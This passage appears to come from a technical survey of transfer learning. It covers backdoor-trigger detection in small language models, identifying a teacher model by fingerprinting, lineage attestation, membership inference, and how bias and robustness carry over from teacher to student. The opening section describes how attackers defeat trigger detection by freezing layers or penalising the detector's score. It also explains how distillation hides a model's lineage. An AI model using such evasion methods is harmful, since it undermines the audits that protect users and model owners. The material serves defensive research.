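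In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as four tokens. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers, so the score does not come from adjusting the method until it worked. Even so, a perfect score on 14 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. Both models have fewer than half a billion weights, and the task was artificial, with the trigger making the model agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. Khilar also cites earlier work in which a different method of detecting poisoned models from their weights was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but far weaker at 7 billion.

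Attackers who know the method can defeat it. The method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers when they froze the early layers it reads, but it recovered none of 16 when they froze more layers than it scans and filled the frozen part with other changes. It also recovered neither of two triggers when the attacker's training penalised the score that the method computes, and those backdoors worked as well as before. Finding the trigger does not repair the model either. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 97%, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor, but the behaviour also depends on other weights. Because the method outputs a token, it could not identify a trigger that consists only of a text's length.

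The method also needs a base model without the backdoor. If the teacher already contains the backdoor, the student inherits it in the same weights, and subtracting the teacher's weights from the student's cancels most of what the auditor is looking for. The student's developer would then have to compare the teacher with its own clean ancestor, which is possible only if that ancestor is public and someone has recorded which model it was.

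## Identifying the teacher and its training data from the student

Comparing a student's weights with its teacher's requires knowing which teacher it came from. Developers often don't record this, and some have a reason to hide it, such as a licence that forbids their use of the teacher. The student's behaviour can reveal its teacher. Separately trained teachers turn the same photograph into different lists of numbers, even if they share a design, and a student's frozen layers produce exactly the same numbers as its teacher's. Anyone with a list of candidate teachers can therefore test each one by building an image that has an unusual effect on that teacher alone, sending it to the student, and checking whether the effect appears.

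### An image that leaves only the bias

Wang and colleagues devised such a test because their attack with crafted images required knowing the teacher. It works on students whose developer froze every copied layer, so that the scores for an image *x* are

S(x) = W_N · T_(N−1)(x) + b_N

The attacker can download each candidate teacher and compute T_(N−1), but does not know the new head's weights W_N or biases b_N. For each candidate, the attacker searches for an image x₀ whose representation at layer *N* − 1 is as close as possible to a list of zeros. If the candidate is the true teacher, the first term nearly vanishes whatever W_N contains, and

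S(x₀) ≈ b_N

The biases differ little from class to class, so the student gives every class about the same probability. A student of another teacher computes a nonzero representation and, as usual, gives some classes noticeably higher probabilities than others.

To measure how evenly the student spreads its probabilities, Wang and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For *n* probabilities p_1 to p_n that add up to one, it is

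G = (1 / 2n) · Σ_i Σ_j |p_i − p_j|

With three classes, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give 0.007, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.65.

They tested seven students, each from a different teacher. Ordinary photographs gave coefficients between 0.648 and 0.999. Feeding zeros into the head gave coefficients below 0.011 for every student, which confirmed that the biases alone are nearly equal. They then made ten images for each candidate teacher and averaged the results. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the true teacher and at least 0.443 for every other candidate, so a cut-off of 0.1 separated the true teacher from the rest. The test also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 that had the same design but different weights.

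The method fails once the developer retrains deeper layers. An image that zeroes the teacher's last representation no longer zeroes the student's, because the student now computes that representation with different weights. On the traffic-sign and flower students, the coefficient never fell below 0.839. Aiming for zeros at the last frozen layer would not solve the problem, because the retrained layers above would still add their own biases and pass them through new weights, and the resulting scores need not be equal. A high coefficient for every candidate could therefore mean that the true teacher is missing from the list or that the developer retrained more than the head.

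### Pairs of images that only one teacher confuses

The Gini test also needs the student's probabilities, and many services return only the most likely label. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, showed that the label is enough. Their method takes an ordinary photograph *x* and builds a second image x′ from a plain grey one, adjusting the pixels for 30,000 steps to minimise

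‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

where F is the part of the candidate teacher that students copy. Nothing requires x′ to look like *x*, and for deep layers it looks like noise. A student of that teacher will usually give both images the same label, while a student of another teacher has no particular reason to. The attacker sends many such pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the most matches. If even the best candidate matches on fewer than 30% of its pairs (75% for a task with two classes), the attacker concludes that none of them is the teacher.

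Chen and colleagues tried to identify the teacher of each of 126 students with frozen layers, fine-tuned from seven teachers for six tasks. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct, starting from photographs | Correct, starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% | 19.84% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.13% | 42.06% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24% | 50.79% |
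| 50 | 700 | 100% | 62.70% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65.08% |

The attacker can reuse the pairs on any other student of the same teachers.

Deep layers provide most of the evidence of which teacher a student came from. When all but the last two blocks were copied from the teacher, and the attacker had to work out where the copying stopped, accuracy fell to 65.87%. This fits the earlier finding that shallow layers learn much the same features in every network, so a pair of inputs that matches at a shallow layer of one teacher will tend to match in others too. Retraining some of the copied blocks also tended to lower accuracy. The evidence weakened most in designs that rescale each layer's values with stored averages, possibly because fine-tuning updates those averages and shifts the whole representation.

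The method is less reliable when the true teacher is not among the candidates. It wrongly identified a teacher for 5 of 18 students of a network outside the candidate list, and for 5 of 36 networks trained from scratch. False matches are common because the student doesn't recognize many of the images and may put them all in one class. On a dogs-versus-cats task, for instance, pairs made for VGG19 matched 66% to 86% of the time on students of VGG16, compared with at most 13% on a task with 100 classes.

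Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule, which ignores matches on the most frequent label and requires at least seven other matches. Every identification that passed was correct, even with random noise, but with noise only 41 of the 126 students produced enough evidence. These figures cover only students whose teacher was on the list, so they don't show how often the rule would accuse the wrong teacher when the true one is missing.

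Two countermeasures reduced the attack's success on 21 students that sorted small pictures into ten classes. Cropping each image slightly and enlarging it cut correct identifications from 21 to 13, but lowered the students' average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining the student to move its representation away from the teacher's, as Wang and colleagues had proposed, cut correct identifications to 7, still more than the 3 expected from guessing, and raised accuracy to 79.1%. Attackers who targeted shallower layers to get around the defences did worse.

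Chen and colleagues also tested whether an investigator could trace students back to a teacher with a known backdoor. They used Yao's method to plant backdoors in three teachers and included the clean versions as candidates. Their tracing method picked the correct teacher from the six candidates for 19 of 27 backdoored students and 15 of 27 clean ones. Each backdoored teacher was fine-tuned from its clean counterpart, so the two had similar representations and were hard to tell apart. An investigator faces the same difficulty whenever someone has tampered with a popular model and re-released it.

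### Lineage tests that compare weights

Querying a student can show which teacher it resembles, but an owner who accuses a company of breaking a licence needs stronger evidence. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (January 2026), Shang, Li and colleagues assume that a court or another authority can obtain the suspect model's weights. They test whether one model, the child, was fine-tuned from another, the parent.

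The idea is that what the child kept of the parent's knowledge, together with what fine-tuning changed, should add up to what the parent knew. To represent the change, the test builds a third network from three sets of weights:

θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and the child, and θ_0 is the weights the parent's training started from. Without θ_0, the difference would be a list of small numbers and not a working network.

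The examiner runs all three networks on the same probe inputs. For image classifiers, these are typical images of each class and images near the boundaries between the parent's classes. For language models, they are 300 questions, each answered five times. A trained encoder then condenses each network's responses into a short vector, *h*, and a small network Φ combines the vectors of the child and the third network. The score is

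score = cosine similarity of h_P and Φ(h_C, h_Δ)

Shang and colleagues trained the encoder and Φ on models with known relationships. In one family of image classifiers, the scores were about 0.83 to 0.88 for parent and child, about 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparent and grandchild, and below 0.2 for unrelated models. A threshold of 0.3 therefore separated related models from unrelated ones, and a threshold of 0.7 identified direct parents.

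The table compares this test with Neural Phylogeny, an earlier method that uses only similarities between weights. The classifier results cover families of three generations, so the most distant relatives are grandparent and grandchild.

| Models | Descendants recognised | Unrelated models wrongly flagged | Neural Phylogeny: recognised | Neural Phylogeny: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 99–100% | 0–2% | 42–73% | 7–21% |
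| Stable Diffusion 2 (image generator) | 100% | 2% | 91–94% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 97% | 2% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 99% | 1% | 79% | 21% |

The language-model results come from 27 models in the Llama family and 51 in the Qwen family, so they are weaker evidence than the classifier results, which drew on hundreds of models. The paper also includes a proof that unrelated models cannot pass, but the proof assumes that the difference between two unrelated models lacks the structure that fine-tuning produces. That assumption is close to what the proof is meant to show, so the measured error rates are better evidence.

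Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can try to disrupt the test. Deleting 10% of a classifier's weights before fine-tuning had little effect. Distilling the model into a smaller network of a different design worked better, because the copy has no inherited weights to compare. The examiner must first distil the copy back into the parent's design. The test then identified 76% of the copies that classified 65.43% of images correctly, and 36% of those that classified 48.62% correctly. Distillation therefore hid some copies, but all of them were much less accurate than the original network, which scored 89.90%.

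In a licence dispute, the owner would first query the suspect model and compare its behaviour with the original's, then ask for its weights through legal channels. The authority would also need the parent's initial weights and probe data, which the owner may not have kept. Shang and colleagues could not get the initial weights of Llama 3.1, so they used the released Llama model instead and treated its first fine-tuned versions as the parents. A false claim to own a student's teacher is somewhat harder to settle, because the claimant may hold a genuine relative of the student, such as its grandparent. The test ranked a true parent above a more distant relative or an unrelated model 95% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the model family. These disputes were all simulated, and a positive result would show only where the weights came from, not whether the licence allowed their use.

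Tracing the descendants of a flawed teacher is a different task because it means searching many models, most of them unrelated. At the error rates above, a search through 100,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 1,000 to 2,000. That many false matches is acceptable for choosing which models to test for the flaw, but too many for warning developers directly. The subtraction also requires parent and child to have the same design, so the search would miss distilled copies unless someone converted each one first.

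### Records from the teacher's training data

A student may also carry information about the data that trained its teacher. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a record, such as a photograph or a medical scan, tries to determine whether a network trained on it. The answer can be sensitive, since a patient whose scan helped train a network for some disease probably has that disease. These attacks work because networks tend to respond differently, often with more confidence, to records from their training data.

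Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, studied an attacker who can only send images to a network and read the probabilities it returns. The attacker trains a substitute teacher and student on similar data, and so knows which records were used to train them. The attacker then trains a classifier on the substitutes' probabilities to tell members (records used in training) from non-members, and applies it to the real network. Zou and colleagues trained a teacher on photographs of 101 kinds of object and fine-tuned every layer for three other tasks. They used AUC to measure how well the attack ranked members above non-members, where guessing gives 0.5.

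| Network queried | Records the attacker asks about | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher's training data | 0.906 |
| Student | Teacher's training data | 0.495–0.528 |
| Student | Student's own training data | 0.954–0.998 |

They concluded that a student does not reveal which examples its teacher was trained on. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, but they gave the attacker access to the student's hidden layers and froze some of the layers copied from the teacher.

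The attacker trains a substitute student from scratch on data like the student's, so the substitute inherits nothing from the teacher. The attacker then feeds the same images to the real student and the substitute and compares their representations at a hidden layer, assuming that the difference reflects what the real student got from its teacher. The attacker uses these differences as examples of what the teacher's records look like, and classifies a new record by how close its representation is to them.

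With an ImageNet teacher and the first three of its five parts frozen, the attack's accuracy was 58.1% using a student trained on 100 kinds of everyday pictures, 63.2% using a flower student and 72.8% using a student that told cats from dogs. Guessing would give 50%. Freezing more layers generally made the attack more accurate. In a separate comparison using the cat and dog student, accuracy was 63.7% with two parts frozen, 66.4% with three and 80.9% with four. The two figures for three frozen parts, 72.8% and 66.4%, differ, so gaps of a few points mean little.

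The results also call for caution because Wu and colleagues used random noise as the examples of non-members when they built the attack. Telling a photograph from noise is much easier than telling a training photograph from a similar one that the teacher never saw. The researchers did run the relevant test, on a balanced mix of members and non-members held back from training, but real members are usually rare. Based on the accuracy and precision reported for the cat and dog student, the attack recognised about 63% of members and wrongly flagged about 17% of non-members. At those rates, if one record in a hundred were a member, fewer than one in 25 flagged records would be members.

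The two results are compatible. Zou's attacker saw only probabilities for the student's new classes, which don't include the teacher's confidence in its own labels, and full fine-tuning had changed all the underlying layers. Wu's attacker could read the hidden layers directly, and many of them still held the teacher's exact weights. With only two parts frozen, Wu's attack through the student with 100 classes was right just 52.7% of the time, which is close to Zou's result. Zou and colleagues found that freezing made the student's own training records harder to detect, since fewer weights could memorise them, while Wu and colleagues found that it exposed more about the teacher's records.

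The evidence suggests that a fully fine-tuned student leaks little or none of its teacher's data to an attacker who can only query the student. Neither experiment tested the same attacker on a student with frozen layers, where the scores are a direct, though compressed, function of the teacher's representation. If the teacher is public, an attacker who has identified it from a fingerprint can download it and test whether a record was in its training data. Any privacy the student provides therefore matters mainly when the teacher is private.

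## How bias and robustness pass from teacher to student

A developer who knows which teacher a student came from can examine that teacher for flaws and strengths, but retraining may have removed some of them. Two properties matter to many developers. One is robustness, the ability to withstand adversarial examples. The other is bias, a systematic tendency to rely on something irrelevant, such as a person's gender. (This bias has nothing to do with the constants that a layer adds to its sums.)

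### Adversarial training and the student's accuracy

Developers usually make a network robust by adversarial training. Before each correction of the weights, the training program attacks the current network, altering every photograph to raise the loss as far as a fixed budget ε allows. It then trains on the altered photographs with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ), while adversarial training looks for weights that

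minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum over all changes δ where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Running an adversarial attack at every training step can make training about ten times slower, and it makes the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 teachers with different budgets, which limit how much the attack may change an image. ImageNet accuracy was 75.80% with ordinary training and 62.83% with one of the larger budgets.

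Salman and colleagues found that robust teachers often produced more accurate students than ordinary teachers did. This was surprising because robust teachers tend to be less accurate themselves, and more accurate teachers generally produce more accurate students. They fine-tuned both kinds of teacher for twelve tasks and picked the best design and settings for each. These are the accuracies for six of the tasks.

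| Student's task | Head only, ordinary teacher | Head only, robust teacher | Full fine-tuning, ordinary teacher | Full fine-tuning, robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Car models | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
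| Scenes | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

Across the twelve tasks, the robust teacher's advantage averaged about 5 points when only the head was trained and less than 1 point after full fine-tuning. More than half of the 5 points came from the two CIFAR collections, whose pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarged to ImageNet size, these pictures have no fine detail, so a network trained to ignore small changes loses little on them. The other tasks did best with budgets about a tenth as large as those that worked best for CIFAR. When Salman and colleagues shrank the photographs for these other tasks to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the budget much as it did for CIFAR.

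The experiment also separated the effect of robustness from that of accuracy. Among teachers trained with the same budget, the more accurate ones again produced better students. Robustness thus seems to improve the features, while the accuracy lost in gaining it makes them worse, and the best budget balances the two. It is still unclear why robust features transfer well. One hypothesis is that adversarial training makes a network ignore details that people also ignore, so its features become closer to the ones people use.

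### Whether the student stays robust

Salman's team measured the students' accuracy but not how well they withstood attacks. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues had already measured robustness in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019). They took a robust network of 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained those on unaltered pictures from the same task. Retraining only the last blocks did not reduce robustness, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more. The robustness was therefore in the deep representation, and a new head trained on ordinary pictures could use it.

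They then changed the task, froze all the copied layers, and trained only a head, again without adversarial examples. The attack took 20 small steps and could change each pixel value by up to about 2% of the full range for the ImageNet teachers and 3% for the others.

| Teacher's data → student's data | Student of an ordinary teacher, clean accuracy | Student of a robust teacher, clean accuracy | Student of a robust teacher, accuracy under attack |
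|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes → the other half | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |

Under attack, no student of an ordinary teacher scored above 0.05%. Students of robust teachers inherited some robustness, but less than their teachers had. The robust ImageNet teacher scored 59% on clean images and about 27% under attack, so it kept nearly half of its accuracy, while its CIFAR-10 student kept about a quarter. Adversarial training on the new task gave more robustness when there were plenty of images. With very few images per class, using the frozen robust teacher worked better on both clean and attacked images, and training was about three times as fast as fine-tuning on adversarial examples.

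Full fine-tuning can erase the inheritance almost completely. To control this, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving the student's last representation before the head, z(x), away from the teacher's, z_0(x):

minimise the classification loss + λ · ‖z(x) − z_0(x)‖

With λ close to zero, the CIFAR-10 student of a robust CIFAR-100 teacher reached 89.07% on clean pictures but only 0.61% under attack. At λ = 0.005 it reached 79.35% on clean pictures and 17.61% under attack, which made it as robust as the student with frozen layers and 7 points more accurate. Chin and colleagues tested a similar penalty, DELTA, on students of ordinary teachers and found that it made them easier to fool. Holding a student close to its teacher preserves the teacher's weakness or resistance to attack, whichever it has.

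The two teams disagree about clean accuracy. In Shafahi's experiments, the robust teacher always produced the less accurate student. Salman and colleagues noted the conflict but did not explain it. Both teams trained a new head for CIFAR-10 on a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50. With robust teachers of comparable budget, Salman's student scored 93.35% and Shafahi's scored 88.33%. With ordinary teachers, Salman's scored 78.16% and Shafahi's scored 90.49%. The gap is larger with ordinary teachers, which suggests that details of how each team trained the head matter as much as the teacher's robustness. Robust teachers may well help accuracy in some pipelines and hurt it in others.

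### Biases planted in a teacher

Several of the researchers behind the 2020 accuracy study later asked whether a student keeps its teacher's bias when its own training data are free of it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, first gave a mathematical reason to expect that it might. Take a network with a single layer of weights *w* and two classes. One training step on an example *x* with label *y* (0 or 1) is

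w ← w − η (σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ turns the score into a probability. Every step adds some multiple of a training example to the weights. If a direction *v* is perpendicular to every training example, so that v · x = 0 throughout, then w · v never changes. For instance, if one pixel is black (zero) in all the student's images, the weight on that pixel stays exactly as the teacher had it. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than input numbers. A deep network is more complicated, but a similar lack of counterexamples helps backdoors survive clean fine-tuning.

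To test whether a bias also passes from teacher to student, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and left the labels unchanged. The teacher learned to associate the square with dogs. They then added the square to the student's test images, counted how many correct answers became wrong, and compared the result with that of a student whose teacher was trained without the square. They also planted two associations that were more natural. In one, dogs but not cats appeared with people. In the other, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women.

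| Association in the teacher | Student's training data | Only the head retrained | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square and dogs | No squares | Bias persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square and dogs | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly persists | Removed |
| People and dogs | Cats and dogs without people | Persists | Persists |
| Men and old age | Equal numbers of men and women, old and young | Persists | Persists |

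Adding the yellow square to more of the teacher's training photographs made the teacher more sensitive to it but had no such effect on the student, so the strength of the teacher's bias was a poor guide to the strength of the student's. Most of the full results come from ResNet-18. Other architectures lost more of the yellow-square bias when every layer could change.

Balanced data and full fine-tuning removed the student's reliance on the yellow square but not its link between gender and age. One likely reason is that a square in the corner is separate from the rest of the picture, while the cues for age and gender appear in the same face. A teacher that learned to judge age partly by gender may have built features that mix the two, and such features remain useful to the student.

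Teachers without any planted association also passed on biases. ImageNet networks tend to classify any round yellow shape as a tennis ball and any chain-like pattern as a chain-link fence. Salman and colleagues overlaid these patterns on images from CIFAR-10, which has no class for either object. The fine-tuned students' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, with or without frozen layers, while networks trained from scratch were unaffected.

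### The case for the fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion about language models in the same year. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, they fine-tuned RoBERTa into one student that guessed people's occupations from online biographies and another that recognised toxic comments. The first recognised surgeons more often if their biographies used "he", and the second flagged harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". They altered the teacher in several ways, then measured how each student's bias varied across occupations or identity terms.

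The students' pattern of bias changed little when the teacher was altered or removed. When a student started from random weights instead of RoBERTa's, its pattern of bias correlated with the normal student's at 0.93 on occupations and 0.64 on toxicity. Removing gender directions from the teacher's word representations reduced the teacher's bias, but the student was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the surgeon was a man rather than a woman.

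A regression then compared the teacher's bias and the training data as possible sources of the student's bias. For occupations, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in the training data went with a 6.5% increase in the rate at which the student recognised women relative to men. Reducing the teacher's bias by as much as mitigation had for nurses went with a change of only 0.5% in that rate. The teacher's bias mattered more for toxicity than for occupations. A typical difference in the teacher's negative associations with a term went with 3.7% more false alarms, while a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the term in the training data went with 6.3% more.

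These results show that biased fine-tuning data are enough to produce a biased student, but not that the teacher contributes nothing. The web pages used to train RoBERTa and the biographies used to fine-tune it come from the same culture and share many stereotypes, so a student can still learn them from one source when the other is removed. Steed and colleagues ran the opposite test by deleting every fine-tuning comment that mentioned an identity term. The RoBERTa student kept almost all of its original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93), while a network with random starting weights lost its pattern (0.09), so the student's remaining bias evidently came from the teacher. Balancing the pronouns in the biographies did not reduce the RoBERTa student's bias much either.

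They also tried only one of several possible ways to repair the teacher. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that a reduction in bias can carry over. In its method, the developer first fine-tunes the language model on a task with an added objective that penalises bias, then replaces the head and fine-tunes the model normally for another task. This method changes what the network computes, whereas Steed's only subtracted some directions from the network's word representations.

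### Correcting a teacher's bias with modest changes to the data

In image recognition, the best evidence that the student's data strongly affects its bias comes from Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained a ResNet50 teacher to tell men from women, and three less biased teachers to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each teacher on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in false positives, such as detecting bags under the eyes of someone who has none.

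Students of the gender teacher were more biased than the others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags, but not for seven other attributes. The teacher's bias carried over more when the attribute was harder to see than gender and when the student's data linked it strongly to one gender. With enough data, the choice of teacher stopped mattering, at around 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

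In a second experiment, women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags. A student of MoCo, a teacher trained without labels, had a false-positive rate 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising this share to 30% in the training data cut the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Giving the existing photographs of women more weight had a smaller effect, reducing the gap from 45 points to 34 and then 17.

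The method is useful, but this experiment does not show that the teacher's bias disappeared. The student's own data also linked eye bags to men, and weakening that link would reduce the gap even if the teacher had no bias.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied teachers that had been trained on too few examples of some kinds of object. A teacher trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, produced a student that recognised 8.4% of household objects from around the world. A teacher trained on more diverse photographs produced one that recognised 13.1%. Both students were trained on 128 images, 10% of which came from the diverse collection used for the test. Doubling that share to 20%, which meant about 13 more diverse photographs, raised the accuracy of the ImageNet teacher's student to 21.7%. The diverse teacher's student was not given the same increase in this comparison,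 so it may still have been the better choice.

### How far the findings agree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman's team to frozen layers. Freezing explains why balanced data removed the yellow square from one student but not the other. It does not explain why the link between gender and age survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice as many as the eye-bag student needed. What the teachers had learned may matter more. Salman's teacher had learned the false rule itself, on the same task as the student, while Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognise gender, and only the student's data linked gender with eye bags.

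The measures also differ. Salman and colleagues compared students of biased and unbiased teachers on the same data, so any difference came from the teacher. Steed and colleagues mostly measured a student's total bias, which comes from both the teacher and the student's own data. A student can inherit a measurable bias from its teacher even when its own data explain most of the total.

Most of these results can be explained by how much of the student's data bears directly on the biased judgement. Where there is plenty, as with thousands of labelled biographies for occupations, the data influence the student more than the teacher does. The teacher has more influence where there is little or no such data, as when a yellow square never appears or someone has deleted an identity term. Frozen layers strengthen the teacher's influence in either case.

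### Cognitive biases in language models

Instruction data, which teach a language model to follow requests, seldom cover how to weigh odds or resist a misleading number, so by this account the teacher should determine much of how a student handles them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists have found in people. In anchoring, for example, a number mentioned in the question pulls the answer towards it. The researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The normalised difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means an effect opposite to the human one.

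They fine-tuned two teachers, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, on their own instruction data and on each other's, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. They treated each student's scores as a list of numbers. These lists should be similar among students trained on the same instruction data if the data determined the biases, and among students of the same teacher if the teacher did.

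Grouping the students by teacher fitted the scores better than grouping them by instruction data. The random seed had a smaller effect, though biases varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so we can't tell from this result which of these differences matters. These students were also trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, which might increase the teacher's influence. However, results from fully fine-tuned students of Llama 2 and Mistral, two teachers of equal size, supported the same conclusion.

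The teachers' own scores would not have revealed these biases. One is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03 before fine-tuning, both close to no bias. After each model's original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency toward bias and fine-tuning brings it out. A base model may also follow the test questions too poorly for any bias to show in its scores.

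### Auditing a teacher before fine-tuning

Auditing the teacher is most informative when the student keeps the teacher's layers frozen. If the frozen representation responds to a yellow square or changes little under small disturbances, a new head will probably inherit some of that sensitivity or robustness. After full fine-tuning, a good robustness score for the teacher is almost no evidence that the student is robust, so the developer has to test the student by attacking it directly.

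A bias found in the teacher is a reason to test the student for the same bias and to include examples that contradict it in the training data, but it does not predict how strong the student's bias will be. In Steed's occupation task, the correlation between the two models' biases was 0.43, so the teacher's bias accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the student's, and most of that reflected stereotypes common to both models' training data. Finding no bias in the teacher is even weaker evidence about the student, because the student's own data can add a bias and fine-tuning can expose one that the teacher did not show.

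To find out how much the teacher contributes to a student's bias, a developer can fine-tune a second teacher on the same data and compare the two students, as Wang and Russakovsky did. If both are equally biased, changing the data is probably the better first step. If only one is biased, the developer can use the other student's teacher.

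## How retraining changes the copied features

Full fine-tuning usually produces a more accurate student than a linear probe, which trains only a head on frozen layers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that the linear probe is often more accurate on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the student's training data. They trained students on six image tasks and tested them on both familiar images and ten collections of less familiar ones. They also tried training the head alone first and then fine-tuning every layer.

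| Method | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, out-of-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The fully fine-tuned student started from the same features as the probe and could change them to suit its task. It lost accuracy on unfamiliar images because training changed the features more for some inputs than for others. Kumar's team call this uneven change feature distortion.

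### A worked example

A model with two inputs and a single feature is enough to produce the effect. It computes

f(x) = v (b · x) = v (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where *b* comes from the teacher and *v* is the new head. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. The teacher's feature, b = (1, 1), is then perfect, and the student only has to learn v = 1. The head starts at v = 0, and there is one training example, x = (1, 0) with the answer 1.

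The model predicts v·b₁ for this example, so the squared loss is (vb₁ − 1)² and its gradients are

∂L/∂v = 2(vb₁ − 1) b₁

∂L/∂b₁ = 2(vb₁ − 1) v

∂L/∂b₂ = 0

The last gradient is zero because b₂ multiplies an input that is zero in the training data. Full fine-tuning therefore changes b₁ but not b₂.

With very small training steps (the limit known as gradient flow), v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, because v times its gradient equals b₁ times its gradient. So v² − b₁² keeps its starting value, 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when the network's output for the example is correct, which means vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v into v² − b₁² = −1 gives v⁴ + v² = 1, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272.

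The student now fits the training example perfectly. On the new input (0, 1), it predicts v·b₂ = 0.786, although the correct answer is 1. The head v stopped short of 1 because b₁ grew enough to make up the difference on the training example, but b₂ did not grow. Stopping training earlier would not help, since v rises steadily from 0 and is closest to 1 at the end.

A linear probe keeps b = (1, 1), so it has to reach v = 1 to fit the example, and it then also predicts 1 on (0, 1). If the developer then fine-tunes all the weights, they don't change because the loss is already zero. The error thus comes from the head's poor starting value. A head that starts too high causes the opposite error. For example, full fine-tuning from v = 2 ends at v = 1.82 and predicts 1.82 on (0, 1).

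The probe has no disadvantage when the feature is perfect, so this example leaves out the reason to fine-tune. Another example has three inputs, a correct answer of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and a slightly wrong teacher with b = (1, 0.9, 1). The student trains on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with the answer 1.

| Method | Prediction on (1, 0, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 0, 1), never seen |
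|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |

No single head weight can correct the teacher's error, so the probe gets both training answers slightly wrong. Full fine-tuning gets both right but has the largest error on the unseen input. The combined method also gets both right and barely changes the other answers.

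### The general result and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with a linear representation of any size, a linear head and a squared loss. They assumed that the training inputs span only some of the possible directions, that out-of-distribution inputs have components in the others, and that the teacher's features are close to ideal for both kinds of input. The features must also be neither exactly aligned with nor perpendicular to the training inputs. As the teacher's features approach the ideal, the ratio of the probe's out-of-distribution error to the fine-tuned student's approaches zero at every moment of training.

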